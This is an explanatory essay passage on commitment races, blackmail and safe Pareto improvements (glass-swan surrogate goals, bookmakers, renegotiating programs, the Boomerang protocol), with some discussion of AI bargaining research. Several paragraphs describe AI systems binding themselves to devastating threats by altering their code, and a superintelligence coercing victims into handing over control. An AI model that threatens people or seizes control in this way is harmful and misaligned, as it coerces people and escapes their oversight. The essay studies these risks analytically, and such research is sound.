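Yao finds that leaks make collisions less likely. If a faction's softness becomes public, its rival commits as soon as it can, whether the rival is hard or soft. The exposed faction can no longer learn anything from its rival's behaviour before the rival commits, so it waits longer. Exposure makes that faction less likely to get its own reform, but soft factions in general benefit from more leaks because they make fewer disastrous commitments. Blackmail could work similarly, in that a Countess whom everybody knows to be a selective refuser would attract Barons but not collide with them.

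Yao's model fits threats better than most bargaining models do, because failure can be worse than the starting situation. In her example, a civil war, both factions want to change that situation. But the Countess would be happy for hers to last forever, so she has less reason than either faction to end the waiting.

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lectures on bargaining, says that important experiments raise unresolved questions about the theory. To test the thresholds for blackmail, an experimenter would need to let both sides bind themselves, and vary how many people on each side were already bound and whether they had chosen to be.

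### How common committed threateners will be

Kokotajlo is cautiously optimistic, partly because he expects many agents to have defences against exploitation. Threatening such agents wastes resources and starts fights, and everyone else may gang up on the bully first. He also thinks agents who understand commitment races will want to stop being the kind of agent that gives in, so there should be fewer potential victims as this understanding spreads.

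He adds that people have faced similar situations. In some cultures, anyone could swear an oath and would lose much of their status by breaking it. Societies have also developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests get along without rewarding exploiters, and history gives some evidence of how well each idea works among people who disagree about what is fair.

His most interesting example is kidnapping. Most people would probably pay to free someone they love, yet kidnappers don't take a tenth of the population every year, because governments suppress kidnapping. So threateners can be rare even where most of their targets would pay. If the Baron risked a punishment as bad for him as exposure, a slightly more than one in ten chance of being punished would make his threats unprofitable even if no one refused.

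One of Kokotajlo's readers thought he was overestimating people. Many people give in to unsupported threats of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people, or defer to them, might handle threats just as badly, and future threats may be so unlike past ones that human experience is a poor guide. The reader also thought AI could make exploitation much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their workers alive and not too rebellious, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build another AI loyal to it and hand over control.

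Kokotajlo agreed that AI systems that defer to people would be about as good at this as people are, and said much of his worry about terrible conflicts comes from this possibility. He also worries that people will build AI systems that think only about consequences. But he still expects AI systems in general to do better than people, and thinks even systems no better than us would most likely argue, fight occasionally, and eventually set up a stable government.

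*The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why threats might be more common among AI systems than among people. An AI could bind itself to something devastating by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had. Some AI bullies may be hard to retaliate against. They may also care less about their reputations, either because one threat could win them so much or because they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit weakness. Besides, brutal threats and damaging fights already happen among people, especially where there is no government.

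Another reader thought threats would seldom matter much, because a threatener can't make you give up more than the harm he could do to you. A much weaker threatener can't get much, and a much stronger one probably doesn't need your cooperation. Threats therefore matter mainly between parties of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them, and the reader expected both to be rare. Kokotajlo replied that agents could still have reasons to commit too early, though he accepted that threats might matter less on Earth if one AI became far more powerful than the rest.

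Most of these arguments are about whether threatening is worthwhile, so they bear on the Baron's threshold more than the Countess's. If Kokotajlo is right that few agents will bind themselves to threats for gain, the agents who still do so will disproportionately be ones that refusal could never have deterred. Refusing them doesn't benefit the Countess, but it won't harm her much if she meets only one in her life.

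### The stronger faction

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the outcome depends on who supports each commitment. On this view, a commitment matters only because somebody acts on it, so you can defeat it by keeping it from influencing what people do. Blackmailers support a commitment to punish people who refuse, and their opponents support a commitment to ignore blackmail. If one faction is more powerful, people who join the other will do badly. The two sides therefore compete in recruiting and organising members.

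This helps to explain how refusal could survive when no single woman has a reason to refuse. If 1,000 women agree to compensate any of them who refuses a committed Baron, each pays only 0.1 per refusal. The Barons might also form a guild that pays its members to carry out threats. A Baron who threatens women in a city with too many refusers loses money on average, but if enough Barons do it anyway, the refusers may give up, and every Baron will benefit.

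Suppose the two factions keep fighting, and we treat all losses as money. If a fifth of the women refuse, each threat costs the Barons' guild an average of 12 and costs the women 18 more than if they all paid. If half refuse, each side loses 45. If more than half refuse, the Barons lose more than the women, so refusers who make up most of the city can outlast an equally rich guild. The crime bosses would be much harder to outlast, since each of them loses only 1 when a mayor refuses.

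## Ways to limit the damage without settling priority

The Barons' guild and the women who refuse to pay would both keep more of their money if collisions did less harm, whichever faction eventually won. Similarly, one Baron and one Countess may never agree on who should give way, but each would prefer to lose less than 100 when neither does.

Making exposure less painful would reduce the harm from each collision, but there would probably be more collisions. If a failed threat left each of them 20 worse off instead of 100, Barons would go on binding themselves until a third of the women refused, rather than one in eleven. The Countess would lose only 10 more by refusing than by paying, so she would refuse more readily too. The Baron and the Countess need a way to make collisions less harmful without making either of them bolder.

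### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how this could work when people delegate a decision. In its example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament hands the matter to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than it could. If both commissions send armies to claim the desert, there is a war and each country loses 3. If only one sends an army, its country gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each country gets 1.

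A country could also send its leader to claim the desert without an army. No commission would choose this on its own, because an armed neighbour would invade. But the two parliaments can order their commissions not to send armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as being as bad as a war. Each commission then faces the same decision as before, with the same stakes, so it should make the same choice. If those choices would have led to war, two unarmed leaders now claim the same desert, and each country gets 1 instead of losing 3. Every other result stays the same.

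This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how a conflict plays out that leaves no party worse off, whatever strategies they would have used. The parliaments don't have to know how likely a war was or which commission would have backed down. But they must make each order depend on the other, or Bobbesia could send an army to meet Aliceland's leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest doing this with contracts or computer programs that refer to each other. Aliceland's parliament, for example, could tell its commission to send an army to claim the desert unless Bobbesia has given matching orders.

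The guarantee assumes two things about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and removing such options wouldn't change their behaviour. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that labels sometimes matter, because people may coordinate on whatever stands out. For example, a commission with a proud military tradition might hold back less often when sending armies than when sending politicians.

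### The glass swan

The Baron and the Countess can copy the two parliaments. The Countess buys a glass swan that she doesn't care about. Each of them then appoints an agent to bargain over the swan instead of the affair, and to count its destruction as a loss of 100 to each side. The Baron's payoffs are listed first.

| Outcome | What the agents count | What the Baron and the Countess get |
|---|---|---|
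| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The Countess's agent pays | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| Her agent refuses, and the swan is smashed | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

Each agent can use any of the three policies we considered earlier for its side. In eight of the nine pairings, the swan makes no difference. In the ninth, a committed threatener meets a committed refuser, and they destroy an ornament instead of two reputations.

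An ordinary settlement would require the Baron and the Countess to agree on much more. Suppose he is 99 percent sure that she will pay. He expects to gain 8.9 on average, so he won't settle for less. She is 99 percent sure that he will leave her alone, and she means to refuse him if he doesn't. She expects to lose 1 on average, so she won't offer more, and no payment satisfies them both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out the same obstacle in Chicken, where two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both reject a coin toss. But the Baron and the Countess can both accept the swan, because each thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a collision and would like it to be harmless.

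The swan doesn't protect the Countess from blackmail. If her agent would have paid to keep the affair secret, he pays to save the swan, and she loses 10 as before.

### When only the Countess has an agent

Even if the Baron doesn't want to appoint anyone, the Countess can give her own agent a surrogate goal, something the agent cares about so that people will threaten it instead of what she cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. It treats surrogate goals as one of its main examples and explains what the threatener needs in order to go along with one.

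Above all, the Baron must be no worse off threatening to smash the swan than threatening to reveal the affair. If the Countess's agent paid less often to save the swan, the Baron would go back to threatening her reputation. But if smashing the swan did him no harm and the agent still paid as often, he would have no reason not to threaten her. So the agent should take a threat to the swan as seriously as a threat of exposure only when smashing the swan would hurt the Baron almost as much as revealing the affair.

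For example, the Baron could commit to smashing the swan and burning 99 of his own money if the agent refuses. Suppose the agent partially refuses, paying 90 percent of the time in either case.

| | Threat to reveal the affair | Threat to smash the swan and burn 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Baron's loss if the agent refuses | 100 | 99 |
| Countess's loss if the agent refuses | 100 | 0 |
| Baron's average result | −1 | −0.9 |
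| Countess's average result | −19 | −9 |

A committed Baron does slightly better by choosing the swan, and the Countess's average loss falls by more than half. A responsive Baron still leaves her alone because both kinds of threat lose him money. Her remaining loss consists entirely of payments.

The Baron might doubt that anybody would pay to save a glass swan. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent can compensate him for this risk with better terms. For example, she might treat a threat to the swan that would cost the Baron 80 to carry out like a threat of exposure that would cost him 100. But if she paid 90 percent of the time, the Baron would then gain 1 on average, and responsive Barons would start to threaten her. To prevent this, she would have to pay less than eight times in nine. She has to refuse more often if the Baron is harder to convince.

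No terms will help if the Baron has already had himself hypnotized to reveal the affair specifically, because he can't switch to the swan even if he wants to. The Countess therefore has to tell Barons about the swan before they go to the hypnotist, and they have to leave themselves free to accept a substitute.

A Countess who can control her agent this well could order him to refuse everybody, but that would lead to a collision with a committed Baron. The swan instead gives the Baron a slightly better way to do what he was going to do anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar objection to improvements that only one side has to set up. They answer that the other side, like the Baron, may already be committed to resisting any trick that leaves it worse off, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion.

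### Selling the risk

The swan works only if an agent can be made to care about it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead study arrangements in which the players keep their own desires. The players bind themselves to turn each result of a token game, a game of meaningless moves, into real actions and payments, and then they play it. For instance, two drivers could agree on what each will do for every combination of "dare" and "swerve", each write one of the words on a slip of paper, and then act as agreed.

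Since the players' desires haven't changed, the real payoffs must keep the same pattern. We can add a fixed amount to all of one player's payoffs, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without giving that player a reason to choose differently. But this doesn't help the Baron and the Countess. When he leaves her alone or she pays him, neither can do better without the other doing worse. So his payoffs of 0 and 10 have to stay where they are, and keeping the pattern means leaving the third at −100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game can improve on a two-player game with two such outcomes, even if the players can also burn money.

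One way out is to bring in an outsider who buys a stake in the result. In the Baron's case, if money can make up for every loss, he and the Countess might agree that a collision will no longer expose the affair but will leave each of them owing a bookmaker 100. The bookmaker thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a collision, so the two debts together are worth 10 to him on average, and he pays the Baron and the Countess 4 each for them in advance.

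| Outcome | Before | With the bookmaker |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| The Countess pays | 10, −10 | 14, −6 |
| Collision | −100, −100 | −96, −96 |

Both are better off by 4 in every case, and neither has any new reason to threaten or refuse. They don't have to agree on how likely a collision is, because only the bookmaker's estimate affects the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such schemes exist for nearly every game in which the players' total winnings can vary. But the Baron and the Countess still lose 96 each in a collision, and the bookmaker would profit from provoking one.

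### Programs that renegotiate

Computer programs that can read each other's code could agree on a substitute outcome after discovering that they are about to make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting between two people. The first time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second person, the second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both people get 0.

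Each assistant could run a renegotiation program, which adds a step to an ordinary bargaining program. It first checks whether the other assistant also renegotiates. If so, it works out what would happen if both used their ordinary programs. If the result would be wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, the assistants adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their ordinary programs. So two assistants that each insist on their favourite slot could end up with the third slot.

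DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side can expect to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate, assuming each is certain the other won't punish it for that. But there may be many possible improvements, and the two sides could fight over which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. They suggest that a player can avoid it by accepting whatever improvement the other side demands, since it will still do no worse than before.

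DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution that requires less generosity. Each program announces a set of results it would accept, rather than just one, and if the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks a result from the overlap. Each set can depend on the other program, because otherwise a program that added a modest result to its set might end up with it even against an opponent that would have accepted a result better for that program. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each side is willing to add enough results to guarantee that both get at least as much as they would in their own worst outcome that wastes nothing.

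With the payoffs from *The Blackmail Equation*, the outcomes that waste nothing are the Baron leaving the Countess alone and the Countess paying him. The least he gets in either is 0, and the least she gets is −10. So if they are about to collide, they could agree that she will throw 10 into the sea and he will keep quiet. Neither then does better by colliding than by giving way, since he gets 0, as he would by leaving her alone, and she loses 10, as she would by paying. This is the reason for destroying the money, though it looks absurd when they could give it to somebody.

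Unfortunately, with the fallback, the Baron risks nothing by binding himself to threaten, and the Countess risks nothing by binding herself to refuse. If a hundred Barons whom she would have deterred now threaten her, she throws away 1,000. The fallback is an improvement only if it doesn't attract threats from people who would otherwise have left her alone.

### Keeping the fallback from encouraging threats

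DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The Countess's obvious remedy is to offer the fallback only to Barons who would have threatened her without it. A Baron who threatens her because of the fallback would not get it, so he would gain nothing by becoming bolder. This is roughly why the 2024 paper assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation. However, the agenda reports that one of the paper's algorithms makes its offer unconditionally and needs to be reworked.

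The remedy also requires the Countess to know what the Baron would have done without a fallback. Programs in the 2024 paper can check this precisely by reading each other's code. A person, or an AI system with partly hidden workings, might have to rely on a cruder check. The Baron might also rely on a cruder check and bargain harder against anybody known to offer fallbacks.

"Without it" can also mean more than one thing. Suppose nine in ten women in a city have agreed with the Barons to use glass swans, so that most collisions are harmless. A Baron commits to threatening every woman in the city on the same terms, whether or not she has a swan. He would treat a woman with a swan the same way if she gave it up, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence, so he isn't taking advantage of the women with swans. But he would have left a woman alone if he had known from the start that she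 had no swan. He therefore lacks foreknowledge independence, and the women without swans are worse off as a result. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition a safe Pareto improvement needs.

If it needs the second, the order of the Countess's steps matters. Suppose she first binds her agent to refuse everyone and then makes him care about the swan. She chose to refuse knowing that a collision would not hurt her. The Baron can reasonably complain that she would have paid if her own reputation had been at stake, and he may decline to threaten the swan. If she instead gives the agent his surrogate goal first and then lets him choose the policy, he has something to lose when he chooses. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if people adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

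This is one reason the agenda focuses on AI. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers will accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to ask, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to study when each party would voluntarily agree to one.

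### Commitments with a waiting period

All these methods make a collision less harmful. People could also avoid some collisions if they could compare their commitments before these became final. For example, the Baron might bind himself to threaten the Countess unless she is already bound. But as DiGiovanni notes, someone who makes an exception like this may fear that the other side will exploit it.

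A protocol called Boomerang tries to solve this by setting rules for who may make an exception for whom. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a driver's discarded steering wheel flies back to him before the crash, giving him one last chance to catch it. The protocol needs an institution, such as a blockchain network or an international body, to record when people make commitments and to enforce them.

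Suppose the Baron registers a commitment to threaten the Countess at noon on Monday. At one o'clock, before she has heard about it, she registers a commitment to refuse all threats. Neither commitment takes effect for a week, and before then each of them submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw their own. Because the Countess registered second, only she may make her decision depend on the other's.

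Her safest choice is to withdraw if the Baron keeps his commitment and to keep hers if he withdraws. She loses 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. If she decided to refuse whatever he did, she would lose 100 in the first case and still nothing in the second. She can't frighten him by deciding to refuse regardless, because her decision stays sealed until his is final. To discourage cheating, the protocol says that anybody who learns of a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment. The Baron knows this, so he expects her to make the safe choice, and he keeps his commitment.

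A ruthless commitment made in a hurry is therefore less useful. The Baron can't present the Countess with a final commitment before she has had time to respond, and once both have registered, neither gains by acting faster. But he still gets paid because he registered an hour earlier. If she had registered first, he would have withdrawn and she would have kept her money. Boomerang gives priority to the first person to register only by convention, so both sides still have a reason to register first, though a collision is less likely.

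The waiting period also gives both sides time to find a better outcome than one of them giving way. In one example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and Alice registered first. If she goes straight and Bob swerves, she gains 10, while he drives into a shrubbery and loses 20. Bob offers to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would then gain 11 and he would lose only 1. But his promise becomes final after her commitment does, and she won't withdraw unless she can be sure he will keep it. An additional rule therefore lets Bob permit her to make her decision depend on his. She may decline if she would rather hold out for a better offer.

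The easiest way to defeat the protocol is to make a commitment outside it. A Baron who doesn't want to wait a week can still go to the hypnotist, so the system works only if nearly everyone uses it and finds other commitments less convincing. Someone who registered second might also refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also destroy good reputations. The Countess could also announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal it for her. Nobody else would know enough to cancel it, but people who trusted the intermediary would believe her.

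### Choosing a policy before studying opponents

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent should keep thinking about bargaining while avoiding detailed thoughts about its adversaries. This is a waiting period that the agent can impose on itself. A young Countess, for example, could commit only to studying bargaining in general and opening no letters from Barons until she has settled on a policy. She would then choose with more understanding than if she had rushed to the hypnotist, and no particular Baron's commitment would have influenced her.

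She can buy a glass swan at the start, before deciding whether to pay or refuse. One of Kokotajlo's readers favours a similar approach for AI. People would concentrate now on getting something like a safe Pareto improvement in place before it is too late, and leave the choice of bargaining policy to more capable systems later.

Putting off the choice also has limits. The best policy depends partly on how many Barons are already bound and why, and the Countess can't investigate this closely without learning what she meant to avoid learning. Some Barons may also have bound themselves without waiting to see what she would choose. If one of them comes to her door while she is still studying, she has to pay or refuse him that day, and her swan will help only if he is willing to threaten it.
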